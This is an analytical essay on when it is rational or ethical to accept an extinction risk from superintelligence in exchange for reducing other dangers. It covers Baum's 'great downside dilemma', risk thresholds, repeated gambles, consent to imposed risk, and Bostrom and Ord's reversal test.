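Even someone who avoids all these biases can go wrong when comparing the risk of advanced AI with the dangers of a world without it. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, asks whether humanity should launch an AGI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. Choosing to launch because 50% is less than 60% is sound only under five conditions. The choice must be between launching now and never launching, and the AGI must remove nearly all of the 60% risk. Both figures must rest on the same view of how competent people are. The losses on the two sides must be comparable, and people must not be able to reuse the argument to justify one gamble after another.

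### Choosing the right alternative

People who decide not to launch superintelligence now might build it later, never build it, or rely on narrow AI, which works only in particular areas such as vaccine design. Baum considers narrow AI unlikely to take over the world, because a takeover would require ability in many areas at once.

Suppose narrower AI could cut Omar's baseline from 30% to 12% a century, and 20 years of safety research could cut the risk from launching superintelligence from 10% to 3%. Suppose also that a successful launch ends all other dangers.

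| Choice | Chance of surviving the century |
|---|---|
| Never build advanced AI of any kind | 70% |
| Rely on narrower AI for the whole century | 88% |
| Launch superintelligence now | 90% |
| Rely on narrower AI for 20 years, then launch | 95% |

Launching now looks excellent beside the first row, but it is worse than the last.

Waiting also keeps options open, because a government that waits this year can still launch next year, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. Suppose Omar's 10% means there is a one-in-ten chance that the system has a fatal flaw, and that a year of research would reveal it. He could then launch the system only if it were sound. Humanity would have about a 97% chance of surviving the century, compared with 90% if he launched at once, even though it would face the other dangers for an extra year and would have to go without superintelligence if the system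 were flawed.

Someone who wants to launch early can reply that the safest options may not be available. Baum notes that nuclear weapons require exotic materials, whereas an AGI could run on any sufficiently powerful computer, and that progress in narrow AI may make AGI easier to build. Preventing AGI might require people to give up much of modern computing. If the plan in the last row could fail and lead to a reckless launch with a 20% risk, launching now would be better if the plan's chance of failing were above about 31%. A fair comparison therefore has to use a policy that governments could carry out and include the chance that it fails.

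### Counting only the risk that AI removes

Suppose AI reduces the risk of ruin from other causes from *b* to *b*′ without eliminating it. Humanity then has to survive both the launch and the remaining dangers, which has a probability of (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*′), compared with 1 − *b* without AI. Building AI improves the odds only if

*a* < 1 − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *b*′).

If AI cuts the risk from other causes from 10% to 5%, the highest acceptable risk from AI itself is 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%. The simple rule would allow 10%.

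This changes the answer to Baum's question. If the risk without AGI is 60%, an AGI with a 50% risk improves humanity's chance of survival only if it cuts the other dangers to below 20%. If it halves them to 30%, the chance of survival falls from 40% to 35%.

The comparison also shouldn't credit AI with safety that people could obtain without it. If better vaccines and treaties would reduce a 10% baseline risk to 7%, and superintelligence would reduce it to 5%, the highest acceptable launch risk is about 2.1%. If AI adds more danger than it removes, for example by helping people make biological weapons, no launch risk is acceptable on grounds of survival.

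Omar could answer that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove nearly all other dangers, so that *b*′ is close to zero. But developers may have to restrict an AI's powers to make it safe, and a restricted AI can protect people from fewer dangers. An unrestricted AI that carries a 10% risk and ends every other danger gives a 90% chance of survival. A restricted AI with a 3% risk does better only if the remaining risk from other causes is below about 7%. Advocates who cite the unrestricted AI's powers alongside the restricted AI's risk are combining two different systems.

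### Doubts that apply to both risks

Many people expect a catastrophe without AI because they think governments are short-sighted, rivals cannot trust each other, and officials ignore warnings. The same governments and rivals would be in charge of building superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people are too incompetent to avoid nuclear war should also doubt that they will build AI safely.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% without AI and 3% from AI if institutions work well, and 30% and 40% if they work badly. Omar thinks they work badly, so he should compare 30% with 40% and refuse to build AI. He would wrongly decide to build it if he kept his 30% baseline but borrowed a 10% estimate of AI risk from people with more faith in institutions.

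A shared cause is not by itself an argument against AI. If AI would remove the whole baseline risk, humanity faces one danger or the other, so Omar can compare them directly once both figures allow for bad institutions. Bad institutions also weaken the case for waiting, because they would use the time poorly. If safety research cuts the AI risk by 3% a year instead of 10%, Omar's threshold in the timing model rises from 3.4% to about 10.5%. But his estimate of the AI risk should also rise, perhaps by more than the threshold does.

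He could also argue that the two tasks require different kinds of competence. To prevent nuclear war, every nuclear power has to avoid disaster every year, whereas a single careful team might need to build a safe superintelligence only once. Some dangers, such as supervolcanoes, do not come from bad institutions. These are good reasons to be more hopeful about AI than about nuclear weapons. But the careful team would have to finish before any careless one, and that depends on the governments and rivals Omar distrusts.

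### Adding deaths to extinction

About 0.8% of humanity dies each year. If AI could prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would lead to the same expected number of deaths as a 0.8% risk of extinction. The two are equally bad only if extinction is no worse than eight billion separate deaths. If extinction is ten times as bad as that because it also ends humanity's future, a year's delay is only as bad as a 0.08% risk, or a 0.008% risk if extinction is a hundred times as bad.

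A person who adds the two kinds of loss together may also count some deaths twice. Nearly everyone alive today will have died of ordinary causes by 2110, so a nuclear war that year would shorten few of their lives. The war therefore adds little to the baseline on a person-affecting view that leaves out people not yet born, but it could be the most important part of the baseline on an impersonal view, which counts them.

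Baum gives another example of how much the ethical view matters. Suppose an AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population, with no decline in the quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the AGI. If success would instead multiply the population by a thousand, someone who cared only about expected population would accept up to a 99.9% risk of extinction. Most people would reject that bet, so they cannot be judging AI by expected population alone.

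A defender of the comparison doesn't have to settle which ethical view is correct, because the same action is sometimes best on different views. In the timing models, with an AI risk that falls by 10% a year, Omar's threshold is about 3.4% if he cares only about humanity's survival and about 21% if he cares only about how long existing people live. On either view, he should launch if the AI risk is below 3.4% and wait if it is above 21%. If the risk is 10%, he should wait on the first view and launch on the second, so he has to say how much weight he gives to each.

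Bostrom avoids adding the two kinds of loss by counting only existing people, and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers that result.

### Using the argument again

If a 10% risk of extinction is acceptable once because the world is dangerous, someone can make the same case for the next risky technology. Taking seven 10% risks in a row would leave humanity with about a 48% chance of survival (0.9^7).

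The essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* takes this reasoning further by comparing repeated gambles to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has about a one in 80 million chance of surviving. The essay concludes that people have to stop accepting extinction risks now, because anyone who plans to stop later can always find a reason to put it off.

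Repeated gambles make extinction nearly certain only if the risks do not shrink quickly enough. If the first gamble carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving all of them, however many there are. The essay also makes exceptions to its ban on risking extinction if AI would convincingly lower the total risk, or if the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

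A better reply, from a reader of the essay, is that a successful superintelligence could end the series of gambles by making humanity permanently safe. But the reader also thought the risk of literal extinction from other causes was tiny for the foreseeable future, and wanted governments to coordinate a pause of at least several decades. The reply therefore helps Omar only if he is right about the baseline.

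Whether the comparison is coherent also depends on how people build superintelligence. They may launch a series of increasingly powerful systems, each with its own risk. If every launch improves humanity's odds of survival, the final odds must be better than the original ones. Seven launches with a 10% risk each would leave about a 48% chance of survival, so they could all improve the odds only if humanity started with less than a 48% chance of surviving without AI. Anyone who uses the argument consistently can therefore accept only a limited total risk, and each launch uses up some of it.

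Unforeseen dangers can push the total risk above the level people meant to accept. Suppose each system creates an unexpected 12% risk, which the next system can remove at a 10% risk. Each launch would be the better choice at the time, but seven of them would leave at most a 48% chance of survival. People who want to avoid this have to ask before the first launch whether it is likely to make others necessary.

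### Who agreed to the risk

A comparison can meet all these conditions without addressing who has the right to make it. Surgery patients decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, but people who launch superintelligence would endanger everyone else too, and nobody could opt out.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used American accident records to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for the benefits of technology. He found that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Taken literally, this would mean that people who would choose to run a 10% risk for the benefits of superintelligence would tolerate only about a 0.01% risk imposed on them by others for the same benefits.

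However, the figure of 1,000 is unreliable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that accepted risk rose much more steeply with benefits for involuntary activities than for voluntary ones. The curves cross, so the ratio between them is not constant. The involuntary curve also rested on only four points, and the position of one of them, natural hazards, was arbitrary because Starr had assigned it no benefit. Starr estimated electricity's yearly benefit at about $1,000 per person, but another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people accept it.

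Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of death from disease, much as they might compare AI risk with the baseline. By that standard, a 10% AI risk spread evenly over a century would look small. But his evidence was that more people traveled by car and plane as this became safer, until the risk approached that of disease. Otway and Cohen point out that other things had changed too. For example, disposable incomes grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so more people could afford cars.

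Starr's method has a more basic problem when applied to superintelligence. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone.

People have occasionally taken a risk on humanity's behalf even though no danger in the baseline justified it. In 1974, the astronomer Frank Drake and colleagues used a radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message toward stars 25,000 light years away. Baum notes that nobody knows whether aliens who received it would help humanity, harm it or ignore it. The danger may be tiny, but everyone on Earth shares it, and no reply could arrive until about 50,000 years after the message was sent.

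Aircraft and nuclear plants also endanger people who had no part in designing them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on the judgments of 272 experts, explains that mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability help protect the public in such industries, but comparable protections for AI are new or absent. The experts mostly assigned responsibility for AI risks to developers and to governments and other regulators, but often considered other groups most vulnerable to those risks. Even strong liability laws would do little about the risk of extinction, because there would be no survivors to bring claims.

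### Whether a small risk means accepting millions of deaths

The forum poll on the highest acceptable p(doom) led to a dispute about imposing risk. One member argued that the question amounted to asking what share of humanity someone was willing to kill in expectation. They said that a million people was as monstrous an answer as a billion, and that neither immortality nor an end to factory farming could justify the killing.

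The poll's creator replied that even a 0.01% risk of extinction amounts to about a million expected deaths. They asked whether the critic really believed that all other dangers together posed a risk below 0.01% over the next century. They also asked about the billions of people who would die in the coming decades without AGI.

Counting expected deaths is one way to compare building AI with not building it, so it cannot be a reason to reject the comparison. The critic is right that in a world of eight billion people, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and the one-in-three risk that Jones's planner accepts for economic growth means about 2.7 billion. But refusing to build AI also leads to expected deaths. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction and removes a 3% risk from other causes, building it reduces expected deaths from 240 million to 80 million.

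To reject a gamble that would save lives on average, the critic needs a further principle, such as that exposing people to a deadly risk is worse than failing to protect them from one. Many people believe something like this, and it could rule out the gamble. But a ban on imposing any risk would also prohibit driving and most power stations, so the critic has to explain how much risk is too much, or who has the authority to approve it.

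The critic also objected to anyone making the decision unilaterally. In reply, the poll's creator asked whether a 33% risk would be acceptable if the United Nations voted for it. A vote would be fairer than a decision by one company, but if 60% of people voted to launch, the other 40% would face the same danger and, unlike a surgery patient, could not refuse it.

### Delay without consent

Advocates of AI can also use the argument from consent against delay, because people die as a result of delay too. Few of the people whose daily deaths Bostrom counts will have agreed to wait. If governments ban superintelligence, a dying patient who would gladly accept a 50% risk for a chance of a cure cannot take that risk.

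If launching advanced AI required everyone's agreement, any one of eight billion people could prevent it, just as any one of them could force a launch if waiting required everyone's agreement. Neither policy will ever have unanimous support, so the lack of it cannot be a reason to choose one over the other.

But the two policies differ in what they impose. A ban leaves people with illnesses they already had, while a launch exposes them to a new danger that someone else created. A government can also lift a ban later, although this won't help anyone who has died in the meantime. The first point won't persuade people who see no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one, but the second doesn't depend on that distinction.

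In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Haggstrom insists on informed consent, but informing people about this risk is hard. A surgeon can tell a patient how many similar patients died, whereas nobody has launched a superintelligence before, and estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty. Voters could still decide under that uncertainty, as they do about wars and other unpredictable matters. They seem unlikely to approve a 10% risk, since half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused even 1%.

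### Treating the present as safe

Some critics would prefer not to make the comparison and to reject any AI that might cause extinction. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 50% chance of killing everyone in five years, and only a superintelligence with a 10% risk of causing extinction could deflect it. Rejecting the superintelligence would leave humanity with a 50% chance of survival instead of 90%. Almost anyone would compare the two dangers in that case. Defenders of the comparison mainly argue that the same reasoning applies to less dramatic dangers, and that people who refuse to use it are treating the present as if it were safe.

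People may do this because they are used to the present. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred to keep their own service and 5.8% wanted the more reliable service. People who have always lived with 62 million deaths a year might accept them for the same reason.

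Bostrom and Ord propose the *reversal test* to detect this bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side. For example, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about the effects of much longer lives but did not want to make lives shorter. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should have given a reason to think that the present maximum lifespan is best.

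The test works well against someone who says ordinary deaths from aging don't belong in the baseline because the present lifespan is about right. It is less useful against people who oppose superintelligence. Some of them would welcome less AI than there is now, so they pass the test. Others can say the present is far from ideal but the transition is too dangerous.

Bostrom and Ord accept that danger can justify leaving things alone, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They point out that people find it easier to imagine disasters than unfamiliar benefits. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern people, its members could not have foreseen literature or music. They also count an intervention's effects on other dangers, whether it increases or reduces them. But they wrote mainly about a medically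 safe way to increase human intelligence. Superintelligence would be about as large a change as anyone could propose, and they admit that the test is less conclusive for very large changes.

### When the risk comes first

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is meant to answer objections about risk and the drawbacks of change. They imagine that a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and that people use a safe gene therapy to restore their intelligence. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for using the therapy would be strong even if the water had never been poisoned.

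The same argument fails for superintelligence. Suppose a new disease doubles death rates, and people launch a superintelligence with a 10% risk to bring them back down. The launch succeeds, and later the disease disappears. Nobody would switch off the superintelligence to restore the old death rate. But their willingness to keep it is a poor reason to launch one in a world without the disease, because they have already survived the 10% risk when they decide to keep it. The original example does not have this problem because the gene therapy was safe.

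A fairer test would attach the same risk to keeping superintelligence as to launching it. Suppose humanity already lives under a superintelligence that prevents aging and war, but the system is about to fail. Engineers can attempt a repair that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, or they can let the system fail, which would return the world to its present condition. Someone who would let it fail is at least consistent in refusing to launch superintelligence today. Someone who would order the repair but refuse the launch may be giving extra weight to whatever condition humanity is already in. Those two choices would be inconsistent, but the test wouldn't show which one was the mistake.

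### Curing one catastrophe and risking another

Baum, unlike Bostrom, thinks Russian roulette can be a useful comparison. Most people would refuse to play for a million dollars, but a poor person with an illness they could not afford to treat might reasonably accept. Baum uses the term *great downside dilemma* for a choice about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it turned out well but could destroy civilization if it didn't. The right choice depends on how large the risk is and how bad life would be without taking it.

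Solar geoengineering poses a dilemma of this kind. One method is to put particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would stay for only about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic interrupted this work, temperatures would rise rapidly toward the level they would have reached without the particles, when the survivors were least able to cope. Baum calls this a "double catastrophe" and thinks it could cause human extinction.

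The example shows how a technology that removes one danger can make another worse. A nuclear war that humanity might otherwise survive could become fatal if it stopped the cooling. Baum cites estimates that nuclear war has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening each year. At those rates, the chance of a war during 300 years of cooling would be between 26% and 95%. A world that relied on AI to prevent plagues or grow its food could be similarly vulnerable if a war destroyed its data centers.

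Baum thinks that civilization could plausibly endure the worst of ordinary global warming but not the sudden warming that would follow if geoengineering were interrupted. If so, people should refuse geoengineering, however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption. Ruth reasons similarly about AI, holding that avoiding a painful but survivable future doesn't justify risking one that people wouldn't survive. This argument no longer applies if ordinary warming could also end civilization, and Baum mentions scenarios in which heat and humidity over much of the world's land would sometimes exceed what people can survive without air conditioning.

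According to Baum, if humanity were close to nuclear war, living conditions were terrible and nothing else offered any hope, launching a risky AGI might be the right thing to do, or it might be better to suffer through without one. Baum therefore suggests reducing the temptation by improving the world in other ways, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions and helping the poor. Omar should welcome this as much as Ruth does. If governments reduced his baseline from 30% to 5%, he would be safer without superintelligence, and even under the simple rule he would no longer accept a 10% risk to get it.
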